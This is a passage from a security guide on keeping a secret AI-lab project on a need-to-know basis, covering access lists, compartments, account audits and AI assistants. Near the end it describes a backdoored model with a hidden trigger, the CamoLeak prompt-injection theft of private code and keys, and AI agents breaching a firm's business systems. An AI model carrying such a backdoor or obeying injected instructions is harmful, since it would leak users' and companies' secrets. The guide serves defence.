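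The framework is secret. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are mostly big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small laboratory therefore cannot easily find out in advance what the testers will ask to see.

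Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to models only with the laboratories' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A company can end early access on its own, and British testers then learn about the model at the same time as the public.

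An outside tester who wants to know whether a model can break into computers needs enough time with the model, perhaps without its usual safeguards, but rarely needs to know how the laboratory trained it. Their entry on the access list can therefore cover the model's existence and abilities but not its training methods. A government clearance is good evidence that a tester is reliable, but the laboratory still needs to know which colleagues will read the results. The coordinator should ask the tester's agency for those names, and ask whether it will pass the findings to other agencies and whether freedom-of-information law could expose any documents it receives.

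### Foreign nationals and export control

The Department of Defense can share a special access programme with a foreign government only with the approval of the Secretary of Defense, the deputy secretary or someone to whom they have delegated the decision. The foreign government's security office signs a request for each candidate, which then follows the same route as a request for an American. Approved candidates sign their own country's secrecy agreement, because the American form is generally unsuitable for people who are not subject to American law.

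Laboratories often overlook whether a nondisclosure agreement can be enforced in the outsider's country. An agreement written for California may be of little use against a collaborator in Seoul, so a lawyer there should review it before anyone shares anything. If the collaborator has an employer, the employer should sign too.

The US Export Administration Regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when the release happens inside the United States. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with refugee protection, and it does not cover published information. Before the first briefing, the project lead should ask an export lawyer whether a particular training method is controlled technology.

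On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic could not readily separate its customers by nationality, so it suspended the models for all of them. Both models returned on 1 July.

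A coordinator who received such an order for a project with 15 names on its list would need to know within the hour whom it affected. The personnel department or a lawyer can keep the citizenship records and tell the coordinator whether the order affects each person. The access list is a poor place for those records, because other members have no reason to see them and American law restricts hiring decisions based on citizenship.

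RAND's rule that only cleared citizens of one country may have access would be drastic for most AI companies. Conjecture would have lost most of its staff, because most of its employees were immigrants. The rule makes sense for a project that a hostile state would spend years trying to reach, but only if enough cleared people have the skills to do the work.

### Investors, partner companies and families

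An investor usually wants to know whether a laboratory's lead is real and how long it will last. The laboratory can answer with a forecast of costs. If the investor wants proof, a technical adviser whom both sides trust can join the list in the investor's place, look at the results and confirm the forecast. Listing investors is risky because they may own part of a rival or sit on its board, and because they are used to discussing what they know with other investors. If the company's shares are publicly traded, people who have the information may also belong on an insider list.

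A partner that builds products on a model needs to know its abilities, price and release date. A partner that supplies the computers can already see how many machines a project uses and when. The laboratory should find out which of the supplier's staff can see those figures, because a knowledgeable observer would learn a good deal about Alpine from a sudden fall in the computing power used for a model of the same strength.

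A member's family doesn't need to know the recipe, but may need to know that the member will work late until March or be away for a week. Members who can't tell their families anything are likely to reveal too much eventually. Conjecture let people on secret projects tell others that they were on one, but nothing more. It described public information as "information you could tell your mother", and each project should have a sentence or two that fits that description. If a member's partner works for a competitor, the member should tell the coordinator before being read in. This is seldom a reason to exclude the member, but the member may need to avoid taking project calls at home.

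### Deciding on one evaluator

Suppose the laboratory has trained a model with the Alpine recipe and wants to announce that training never rewarded the model for misleading people. The laboratory asks Lena Fischer, who works for an outside evaluator, to check. Rosa Osei, the coordinator, can give her a summary of the project, or access to part or all of it.

| Decision | What Fischer sees | What she can establish | What she could give away |
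|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Two pages by the project team | Whether the team's account is consistent | That the project exists |
| Partial entry | The model, the records of which answers earned rewards, and interviews with the team | Whether misleading answers earned rewards | How the laboratory grades answers |
| Full entry | The code and settings as well | Whether anything else in the recipe affected the model's honesty | The whole recipe |

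The need-to-know questions work a little differently for an evaluator. Ines Moreau, the project lead, already knows the secret and could check the records herself, which would normally be a reason to keep Fischer out. Fischer is needed because nobody outside the laboratory would have reason to believe Moreau. Giving Fischer only a summary would not work either, because it would be the laboratory's own account, which Fischer has to test.

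Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This also helps Osei, since a specific claim limits what the evaluator has to see. The claim here concerns rewards, so Fischer does not need the settings that make training cheap, and Osei chooses partial entry.

Osei adds Fischer to the list on 3 August for the reward records only, with 28 August as the last day. Fischer signs an agreement that mentions Alpine by codename, and she works on the laboratory's laptop. Her manager learns the codename and, at the end, her conclusion. The laboratory has five working days to propose redactions, and may remove details of the recipe but not her findings. She may tell readers that the laboratory removed material and whether her conclusion depends on that material. She will not examine a competitor's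 training methods for eight months.

They also agree in advance on what would justify full entry. If Fischer finds that the model misleads people in a way that the reward records cannot explain, she can ask to read the code and settings for a week, in the laboratory's offices and without taking copies. Osei may refuse, but Fischer may then say publicly that she asked.

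## When it is unclear whether someone is on the list

On 25 May 1944, twelve days before the Normandy landings, King George VI visited USS *Ancon*, an American headquarters ship. A photograph from the Naval Historical Center (2004) shows him inspecting its printing laboratory with two admirals. Probably on this visit, a junior officer kept him out of the ship's intelligence centre, explaining to a superior that "nobody told me he was a Bigot". George Elsey told the story in memoirs published some sixty years later, so the quotation may not be exact.

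The officer refused the king because nobody had told him the king was on the list, even though he did not know that the king was off it. Laboratory staff can follow the same two rules. A person's rank is not evidence that they are on the list, and a member who is in doubt should say no until someone who can settle the question has answered. The refusal probably delayed the king by a few minutes, and a superior could have reversed it at once, but if the officer had let him in, nobody could have made him forget what he saw.

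The rules are harder to follow when the person at the door can affect the officer's career. A laboratory's leaders should promise in advance that nobody will be penalised for turning away someone who later proves to be on the list, and should take it in good humour when they are turned away themselves.

### Where the doubt comes from

Most doubtful cases have one of six causes. The examples below come from Alpine, the invented project that Rosa Osei coordinates and Ines Moreau leads.

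| Cause | Example | What Osei should do |
|---|---|---|
| The list is out of date | She approved an engineer on Monday and has not yet added the name | Correct the list, then answer |
| The list names a team, not people | The data team may see a summary, and a new contractor sits with the team | Decide whether the contractor counts, and write down the answer |
| The person seems to know already | A manager asks how "the Alpine savings" are looking | Find out how the manager heard |
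| The person had the idea independently | A researcher on another team proposes much the same recipe | Consider reading the researcher in |
| The person used to be a member | Daniel Roth, who left in June, asks about August's results | Refuse, and remind him that his access has ended |
| Someone approved the person aloud | An engineer says that Moreau agreed to it last week | Ask Moreau |

Tomas Lind, who prepares Alpine's training runs, usually can't tell these cases apart. The manager who mentions savings may be a new member whose name is missing from the list, or may have overheard something in the lift. So Lind should respond the same way every time and let Osei work out which case it is.

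If Lind discusses the spring results with Roth, the conversation will probably drift to what has changed since, and Lind would have to remember which facts date from before Roth left. Roth is still the most tempting exception, because the two worked together and those results seem harmless to discuss with him. A project lead's "yes" over coffee doesn't complete the procedure if the other members never had a chance to object, even though the engineer is probably telling the truth about the spoken approval.

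### Checking without giving anything away

A member who can't find a person's name on the list should take five steps:

1. Stop talking about the project, even if the other person carries on.
2. Say nothing that confirms the project exists. "I don't discuss who works on what" is true whether or not there is a secret.
3. Ask the coordinator or the project lead, and not the person.
4. Wait for an answer, and treat silence as a no.
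5. Record the question and the answer, so that the next member need not ask again.

OpenAI's staff faced this problem whenever they wanted to discuss o1 in shared offices. Asking "Are you on Alpine?" reveals that the speaker probably is, and the answer is unreliable. A dishonest person would say yes, and so might Roth if nobody had made it clear to him that his access had ended. If the member has already said too much, that is an accidental disclosure, and the coordinator needs to hear about it at once.

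Osei should also check that a questioner is a member before saying whether a named person is on Alpine, and reply through a channel that an impostor could not easily use. If she answered anyone who wrote to her, an outsider could reconstruct the list by asking about each name in the staff directory.

Knowing Alpine's codename does not show that someone is on the list, because the whole company knows it and a visitor could read it on the display outside a meeting room. People who want information also pretend to have it already. Someone who remarks that Alpine "must have halved the bill by now" may be hoping that Lind will correct the figure.

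A denial can also reveal information, as METR warns its staff. Suppose people know that an evaluator is testing an unreleased model from one of four developers, each equally likely. If a member of staff truthfully says that it isn't the first, the chance for each of the others rises from 25 to 33 per cent. A second denial raises it to 50 per cent, and a third identifies the developer. Similarly, if laboratory staff who aren't on Alpine say "No, I'm not on that" and members say "I can't discuss it", anyone can compile the access list by asking colleagues over a few weeks, so members are protected only if everyone gives the same answer.

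Conjecture went some way towards this. If an outsider at a conference asked what the company was working on, employees could mention that it had private and secret projects, even if they weren't on any. The company also wanted what it called "meta-honesty", meaning that an employee who faced a direct question should admit to following a policy that hides things and explain why. But it advised staff to avoid hinting at secrets where possible and to talk about other work. An employee can follow both pieces of advice by changing the subject first and, if the other person persists, describing the policy without the project. Conjecture weakened this protection by also letting employees disclose that they personally were on a secret project, because once some do, outsiders can infer more from their colleagues' silence.

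### Groups without edges

These steps work only if somebody has decided who is on the list, and at Conjecture's middle level, "private", nobody may have done so. Conjecture required each private project's document to state explicitly which groups knew about the project, but it accepted vague groups as a "necessary evil" because it lacked the time to record every conversation. Its example was a note that "Conjecture and Redwood know about this", Redwood being another AI safety organisation. An employee who meets a Redwood intern can't tell from that note whether interns are included, and the project lead may never have thought about it.

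This is a good reason to use the level sparingly, as the company advises. It also explains why an employee must check whether anyone in the newcomer's group already has the information. If a senior researcher at Redwood knows, the employee can ask that researcher about the intern. But from the check alone, the employee learns only that someone in the group knows, not whether the intern is discreet or needs to know. Each disclosure also makes the next one easier to justify, so the whole organisation may eventually know.

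A project lead who would never approve a list of 90 people might readily approve three groups of 30, because the list looks much shorter. If all 90 eventually hear the secret and each is 99 per cent likely to keep it, the chance that nobody leaks is 40 per cent. If each is 95 per cent likely to keep it, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

Vaguely defined groups also affect secret projects, because Conjecture treated the information that could be released about a secret project as private. A member may therefore know exactly what they may repeat without knowing who may hear it.

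Conjecture's rules provide most of a solution. Employees already had to tell colleagues whenever they shared private information with someone new. If one person records those names in the project's document, the laboratory gradually builds a list of who actually has the information. The laboratory can also define a group by a dated staff list, and ask the other organisation's coordinator about anyone who joined later. Conjecture also told staff to keep private information off chat platforms except in small, protected spaces with a clear audience. This is sensible because a chat channel is another group whose membership grows without anyone noticing.

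### A stranger with the same idea

In its training example about a stranger with an idea close to a secret project, Conjecture let the employee listen and find out how far the stranger had got.

Even an employee who mostly listens can reveal knowledge of the project through the questions they ask. A question is safe if the employee could have asked it before joining the project. Any curious researcher might ask "What happens after the first thousand steps?", but "Did you also find that it fails on code?" reveals that the employee has tried it. An employee who usually talks freely about training methods would also give the other person a hint by suddenly going silent.

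In another scenario, the employee hears someone publicly discussing an idea very like a secret project and wonders whether to warn them of the danger. Conjecture advised warning them only if the employee was confident of revealing nothing, and otherwise telling the project lead and the coordinator. Few people should be that confident, because the warning itself suggests that a capable laboratory takes the idea seriously, which may be the most useful thing the speaker could learn. An outsider with only a hunch might drop it after a month, but is much less likely to if a researcher from an AI company has asked them to keep quiet.

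The employee should write down what the stranger said that same day and send the note to the coordinator. If the stranger publishes later, the note helps show that the employee was not the source. The stranger doesn't belong on the access list, but the coordinator should keep a separate record of outsiders who appear to have reached the idea on their own. If the coordinator records three such people within six months, the laboratory would have good reason to ask whether the idea is still worth the effort of keeping secret.

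A colleague who discovers the secret independently needs different treatment, because they may spread it if nobody speaks to them. Suppose a researcher outside Alpine thinks of the same recipe and, not knowing it is secret, describes it to 20 people at a team meeting. Lind should not react, but should tell Osei immediately. She can read the researcher in or, without saying why, ask them to start their own secret project. The second option fits Conjecture's rules, under which anyone could ask to start a project as secret.

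### Visitors whom nobody can vouch for

The Department of Defense checks the identity of visitors to its special access programmes separately from their access. To confirm identity, staff check an official credential and write its number on the visit request. To confirm access, they look the visitor up in a central database. If the facility can't do that, it needs a notice before the visit with the visitor's name, clearance level, contact and purpose, the date, and the programme they will discuss.

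Under the department's rules, a facility "may" refuse a visitor who can't prove that they have the necessary access. The wording leaves room for judgement by trained security staff. A laboratory would do better with "must", because the person at the door may be a new engineer who has to turn away a vice-president. The department lets security officers visit the facilities they oversee without warning so that they can make surprise inspections.

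Its procedure for an unannounced congressional delegation resembles the one for the king's visit. Programme staff contact their manager, who brings in a security officer, who asks a central office what access the delegation should have. The staff who meet the delegation therefore don't have to decide whether a senator's importance justifies an exception to the rules. A laboratory can handle an unexpected board member or regulator in the same way, provided that the person who makes the final decision can be reached.

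A visit notice can last for up to 12 months, or longer with a security officer's approval, and the visitor may lose access during that time. The department therefore requires the security officer to notify everyone who received the notice as soon as the person is debriefed. Otherwise, someone who left the programme in March could still gain entry in November with a notice from January. At laboratories, guest badges and recurring meeting invitations can also remain valid after a person loses access.

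### The chat that nobody checked

All these procedures start only when somebody doubts whether a person is on the list. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed military strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. None of them seems to have noticed that Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*, was also in the chat.

The mistake began five months earlier, according to The Irish Times' *How did the Atlantic editor get added to the White House Signal* (2025), a republished Guardian story citing three people briefed on the White House's internal investigation. Goldberg had emailed Donald Trump's election campaign about an article. A spokesman, Brian Hughes, pasted the email into a text message to Mike Waltz, including Goldberg's phone number in the signature. Waltz's iPhone apparently suggested adding the number to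 Hughes's contact card, and saved it there. In March, Waltz, by then the national security adviser, tried to add Hughes to the chat and added Goldberg instead.

Goldberg received a connection request from Waltz's account on 11 March and joined the group two days later, according to Michigan Public's *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war* (2025). Signal showed him as "JG", according to Mediaite's *An extraordinary twist*. That would not have stood out, because several other members appeared under initials and more than one person was adding people, as shown in the transcripts that the DoD Inspector General (2025) reproduced. Waltz had also asked each official to name a staff member for the group to work with, and they gave answers such as "Dan Katz for Treasury", so an unfamiliar participant could easily have been somebody's deputy.

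Being in the chat seemed to prove that a person was allowed there, because each official could assume that whoever had added the person had checked them. If each of the other 18 of the chat's 19 members had independently had even a 10 per cent chance of asking who "JG" was, there would have been an 85 per cent chance that at least one would ask. When Goldberg left soon after the strikes, the app displayed his name to the group. The next message in the Pentagon's copy came more than a week later, when Vice President JD Vance remarked that the chat was "kind of dead".

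At 11:44 on 15 March, two to four hours before the strikes, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted launch and strike times to a group that included a journalist. He added "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security), repeating a phrase from a secret email that a commander had sent the night before on a classified network.

The Inspector General reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had the authority to decide that the information didn't need classification, but broke department rules by sending it from a personal phone over an unapproved app. The report found that this created a risk to the mission and to American pilots, because the Houthis might have moved people or countered the attack if they had obtained the message. It also found that the department had failed to keep proper records, because some messages were automatically deleted. *Read the full report on Hegseth's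 use of Signal* (Klepper, Toropin and Finley, 2025) quotes his response: "No classified information. Total exoneration." The Inspector General had no jurisdiction over the White House and did not investigate how Goldberg was added to the chat, so the account of the contact card still depends on unnamed sources.

Hegseth had authority over classification but could still be wrong about who was reading the chat. A laboratory's chief executive may likewise be entitled to release a secret and still send it to the wrong person. Telling staff to ask when in doubt would not have helped here, because Waltz presumably had no doubt that he was adding Hughes. Whoever opens a chat for a secret project should compare its members with the access list before anyone posts, require full names and employers, and let only one or two people add members. Anyone who joins should also introduce themselves, so that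 someone added by mistake would have to either speak up or be noticeably silent.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing by default does little harm if an answer comes quickly. Suppose telling one person who isn't on the list creates a 5 per cent chance of losing an eight-month lead, which is an average loss of 12 days. Waiting for an answer harms the project only if the person is on the list, because otherwise the conversation should never happen. If the wait would delay the project by *d* days, and the member thinks the person is on the list with probability *q*, speaking at once does less harm than waiting only when *q* is greater than 12 ÷ (12 + *d*).

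| Time until an answer | How sure to be if the wait causes a tenth as much delay | How sure to be if the whole project stops |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 99.9% | 99% |
| Two days | 98% | 86% |
| Two weeks | 90% | 46% |

These illustrative figures show why a slow coordinator undermines the rule. If the whole project has to stop for two weeks, the laboratory would be better off letting staff act on a guess with a 50% chance of being right. Conscientious people will sense this without the formula and start making exceptions, and they will probably continue after the coordinator has caught up.

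The coordinator can answer most of these questions much faster than they can handle a request to add someone, because they don't have to consult any other member. Checking whether a person is on the list only requires reading it, so a coordinator or deputy should be able to answer within minutes during working hours. The table also assumes that people know how sure they are, but a member who feels 99.9 per cent certain may be right much less often than that. Looking at the list takes less than a minute, so members should do it even when they feel certain.

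People also bypass the rules when the approved route is inconvenient. Two people told the Guardian that the White House had authorised Signal largely because officials in different agencies had no other way to text each other in real time. The DoD Inspector General found that Hegseth had several secure ways to communicate in the room where he spent the day of the strikes. He may have used Signal because it reached everyone at once.

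Refusals are awkward as well as slow. Conjecture wanted its employees to lose "zero social capital" by keeping secrets. It expected a written policy to help, since a colleague who hears the same refusal from everyone has less reason to take it personally. Leaders can help by going through the same check themselves.

If waiting could get someone hurt, the member should give the warning and leave out the explanation. Lind can tell a colleague outside Alpine not to start a particular run tonight, but he should not say how he knows it is dangerous. He should then call Osei, because the colleague may need to know the reason, as the staff at Oak Ridge did.

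## Matching computer permissions and AI tools to the list

Tomas Lind can check Alpine's access list before he talks to a colleague about the settings, but the server that stores those settings uses permissions that an administrator set separately, perhaps months earlier. A laboratory therefore has to set permissions from its list of people and then keep comparing the two.

### From names to permissions

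An administrator can attach a list of accounts to each file. This is precise and works well for a few documents. But a project with 400 files and 24 members would need 9,600 entries, and when one member left, somebody would have to make 400 changes without missing any.

Most companies use roles instead. The administrator creates a role such as "Alpine code", gives it access to the code, and adds people to it, so removing someone who leaves takes one change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND recommend roles starting at the second of their five security levels. The parts in Alpine's list (code, settings and results) would make sensible roles. Roles tend to become too broad, though, because giving someone an existing role is easier than creating a new one when they need a single file.

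At the third level, RAND adds rules that use attributes, which are recorded facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. Such a rule might let a person open the code only if their record includes "Alpine code" and they are using a laptop that the laboratory manages. Priya Nair, the contractor, could then read the code on the laboratory's laptop but not on her own firm's. The rule depends on current records. If nobody has updated Daniel Roth's record since he left the project in June, he can still get in. It is also harder to see who can open a file, because the administrator has to test the rule against every account.

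### The rule for compartments

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that worked for the US Air Force, put the military's rule for secret documents into a form that a computer could apply. Every person has a clearance level and a set of compartments, and every item carries a level and a set of compartments. A person may read an item only if their clearance is at least its level and they hold every compartment it carries:

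level(person) ≥ level(item) and compartments(item) ⊆ compartments(person)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A general with a top secret clearance but no compartments therefore can't read even a confidential item that belongs to a compartment.

The rule can keep members from reading about their own work when a document combines several parts of a project. On Alpine's list as it stood in March, Lind had the code and the settings. A report on how the settings affect the results would carry the settings and results compartments, so Lind could not read it, although he had prepared the runs it described. Minutes of a meeting that touched on all three parts would be open only to Ines Moreau, the project lead, and Rosa Osei, the coordinator. Members should write separate notes for each part, because otherwise Moreau will probably get tired of the complaints and give everyone access to all three.

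Controlling who reads a file does not stop a reader from saving a copy somewhere less secure. Bell and LaPadula therefore added a rule that people may save their work only where the label is at least as strict as the labels on everything they have open. Copying and pasting defeats this rule in ordinary office software. At RAND's fourth level, the operating system enforces a similar rule. It marks every file made from a sensitive one and blocks its transfer to an unapproved place unless there is a logged exemption. Under a strict writing rule, labels can never become less strict, so someone needs the authority to release a harmless summary such as the one Dr. Chen received.

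### RAND's five levels

RAND matches each level of security to an adversary with a certain number of people, amount of time and budget.

| Level | Adversary | What the level adds to control over readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, with no compartments |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need to know, and roles |
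| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named lists, codewords, an agreement for each compartment, and automatic enforcement |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings and staff |

At level 2, only the managers' judgement limits what they share and with whom. At level 3, the company's identity system, which controls logins, takes each compartment's membership from that compartment's list and applies any change to all connected systems. The laboratory also logs transfers between compartments, and an alert goes off if someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place.

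Enforcing the list automatically requires copying its names into the identity system, where other staff may be able to browse them. The administrator should hide these membership lists and let only a few people change them.

Separate keys at level 4 protect one compartment from a break-in at another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an attacker who controlled every server in the data team's compartment would still learn nothing about the recipe. That is true only if the compartments also have separate systems for managing keys and share few or no databases, so independent testers look for forgotten connections between them. Encryption does not protect the recipe from a member who can already read it.

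Level 5 removes the network connection. Two people carry data between buildings on approved media, and the compartments buy equipment from different suppliers so that one corrupt supplier can't expose them all. These facilities can take years to build. Even then, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that they stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

RAND is inconsistent about the level at which written lists begin. Its summary tables include authorisation lists at both level 2 and level 3, but its detailed text puts them at level 3 and describes level 2 as working without documented compartments. The difference matters little, because writing down 15 names takes a few minutes and most of the expense of level 3 comes from the systems that enforce the lists. A laboratory at level 2 should write the list anyway, because otherwise it has nothing to compare its permissions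 with.

### Comparing the list with the accounts

By October, Alpine's list has grown to 24 names. Osei asks an administrator for every account that can reach any Alpine material, and gets 31. Of these, 22 belong to people on the list. Nobody can explain the other nine, and two people on the list have no access.

She has to compare names because the totals can match even when the wrong people have access. If the administrator closed any seven of the nine accounts, there would be 24 names and 24 accounts, but two people who were not on the list could still read the files and two members still could not.

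| Route | Unexplained accounts | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested groups | 3 | The folder is open to a group that contains the night-shift group, which three engineers have joined | Expand every group into names before comparing |
| Administrators | 2 | They can open every folder in the company | Give them access for one task at a time, and log it |
| Backups | 1 | The account copies the folder every night to another team's server | Encrypt the copies with a key that Alpine controls |
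| Chat channel | 2 | Roth never left the channel, and a member added a designer to answer one question | Let one person manage the membership |
| Calendar | 1 | Moreau's assistant can open her calendar, where invitations have documents attached | Link to documents instead of attaching them |

If Osei had asked only about the project's folder, she would have found six of the nine, because the chat channel and the calendar have separate permissions.

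One account may also be shared by several people, and one person may have several accounts. Five people on another team may know the password of the backup account, while Nair may have one account from the laboratory and another from her firm. Osei should find out who can use each account before she compares the accounts with the list. She should also repeat the comparison for each part of the project. Nair is on the list and has an account, so a simple check finds nothing wrong even if she can open the settings as well as the code.

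Osei should check the logs of the nine accounts before closing them. If the night-shift engineers never opened the folder, the administrator only needs to remove their access. If one of them read the settings in August, that engineer should also be added to the record of people who know. The two locked-out members need access just as quickly, before colleagues start sending them copies.

Administrators are harder to exclude, because somebody has to repair the servers. RAND's third level gives them temporary access that requires a stated reason and ends automatically. Someone who maintains Alpine's systems every week might as well join the list.

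METR prevents some of these mismatches by managing the membership of chat channels centrally and blocking staff from sharing a document outside the organisation unless they have explicitly marked it for external sharing. It also reviews access periodically, although its ordinary procedures for opening and closing accounts handle the vast majority of changes. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor assesses the design of the controls on a particular date but not how well they work over time.

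A comparison of accounts also misses copies that nobody recognises as part of the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention researchers' notebooks, email attachments, abandoned code repositories, drafts of conference talks and grant applications. An administrator could search the company's systems for an unusual phrase from the recipe, but would have to know the phrase, so Osei should choose one that reveals nothing.

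An audit of accounts can't find people who were only told about the project, because they never logged in to anything. Osei can find them only by asking. At each quarterly review, she should ask every member whether anyone outside the project seems to know about it, and make clear that members won't get into trouble for answering honestly.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws. The agents exploited weaknesses in sales and administration software supplied by other companies. The Washington Post first reported the story after reading a draft of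 Cathedral's report. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached its model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they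 had fixed it.

The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral argued that flaws in ordinary business software were enough to endanger even the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) also reports this response. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic added that the researchers had first spent days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software. Both timings could be right if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the agents' successful run.

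Cathedral sells security tools, so it gains from an alarming result, and Anthropic gains from a reassuring one. The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is risky for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

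Nobody has published the Slack messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they included an algorithmic insight or only discussion of release dates. But a short insight would fit in a chat message. Salary and job-offer records can also help a rival, because they show which people a laboratory values most.

Conjecture preferred its staff to share secrets by word of mouth, but a transcription tool turns a spoken explanation into a searchable file, often on a supplier's server. When Osei counts the accounts that can reach Alpine, she should include every outside application that can read the company's chat, calendars or recordings. Transcription should be switched off in Alpine's meetings.

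### AI assistants and agents as readers

An AI assistant that searches a company's files typically finds passages related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. If the assistant's own account can open every file, anyone who can question the assistant can in effect open every file too. Osei's comparison would show one unexplained account, but 600 employees might be using it.

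Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code. It may suggest lines from a repository that the programmer has no permission to open, even if the programmer isn't looking for secrets. The programmer may then paste the lines into an open project without knowing where they came from.

Intelligence agencies face a severe version of this problem. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (Fortune, April 2026), German quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for AI systems. If every assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, Raymond said, "compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst who works on Iraq has no reason to read reports from secret sources about Chinese weapons, but could then ask an assistant for the real names of the agency's informants somewhere in Asia.

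Companies such as Unstructured try to prevent this by keeping secret documents out of the model's training. The Iraq analyst's assistant searches a secure library containing only documents for the analyst's own work, and passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers. Many of these systems erase the questions and answers when the session ends. The people who describe this design in the article mostly sell parts of it, but the main idea is sound, because a model can't reveal a document it has never received. The Pentagon was more cautious with its own system, GenAI.mil. More than a million people had signed on by April 2026, but they could use it only for unclassified work.

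A laboratory can limit each search by an AI assistant to files that the person asking may open. Letting the assistant read everything and instructing it to withhold restricted information is much less safe. If it refuses 99 per cent of requests for that information, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

Even a limited search can reveal restricted material if the permissions are out of date. To work quickly, the assistant searches an index of short passages copied from the documents, and each passage has to keep the permissions of the document it came from. If the index updates only once a week, Roth could still get answers about Alpine for up to a week after losing access to the folder. Any summaries the assistant has saved need the same protection.

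### When the model has learned the secret

Training a model on secret documents makes this kind of filtering impossible, because what the model learns is then available to everyone who uses it. The model won't reproduce every document, but nobody can predict which facts a clever question will draw out. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but an assistant that learns too little can't do its job.

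Under the rule for compartments, the model should carry every compartment that appeared in its training documents, so only people who hold all of them may use it. This is safe but restrictive. If a laboratory trained an assistant on three projects with 15 members each, and only two people belonged to all three, only those two would be allowed to use it. A separate library for each project would serve all the members.

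From level 2, RAND tells organisations not to train models indiscriminately on their most sensitive insights if outsiders can see the models' answers. Somebody must review each use of documents containing these insights, and the resulting model must stay within the same security boundary. At level 3, the sensible boundary is the compartment rather than the whole company. Removing what a model has learned from a document is harder than deleting the document from a library, and may mean discarding the model and training another.

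Security staff at leading AI companies also worry that someone could tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until it encounters a certain phrase or date, then copies secrets to a less secure place. RAND cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden trigger can survive such training, but it did not involve models stealing secrets.

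### Assistants that outsiders can manipulate

An assistant that has only its user's permissions can still leak anything that user is allowed to read. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw called CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. They used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read, to extract source code and access keys from private repositories. The victims were allowed to open those repositories, so checking their permissions would not have stopped the theft.

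At RAND's fourth level, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to another company. An AI laboratory can run its own model instead, which keeps the code away from an outside supplier but doesn't prevent prompt injection. The laboratory should also stop an assistant that can read Alpine's files from opening web pages or sending messages outside the project.

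An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, usually needs permission to write. If Lind asks an agent to find out why a training run failed, it may read the settings, save a report in a shared folder and leave a detailed log that another team can open. Each agent should have its own account, with access only to the part of the project its task requires and only until the task ends. Its notes and logs should have the same restrictions as the files it read. METR already restricts its evaluation transcripts in this way.

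Osei should list Alpine's agents alongside its people, with the name of the person responsible for each agent. An agent is easier to remove than Roth was, because an administrator can delete its notes and logs. If nobody has used them to train a model, the agent will then start its next task without the secret.

Before staff start using an assistant, the laboratory should test it from the accounts of a current member, a former member and somebody who was never on the list. The tester puts a harmless invented phrase in an Alpine document and asks questions that should lead to it. Only the current member should get the phrase. The test must include that member's account, because otherwise an assistant whose search is broken would appear secure.

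A few questions are not enough to test for leaks. If 40 independent questions from an account outside the project produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 questions with no leaks. A program can ask them overnight, and should repeat them whenever the model, the index or the permissions change.

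## What to do when the secret gets out

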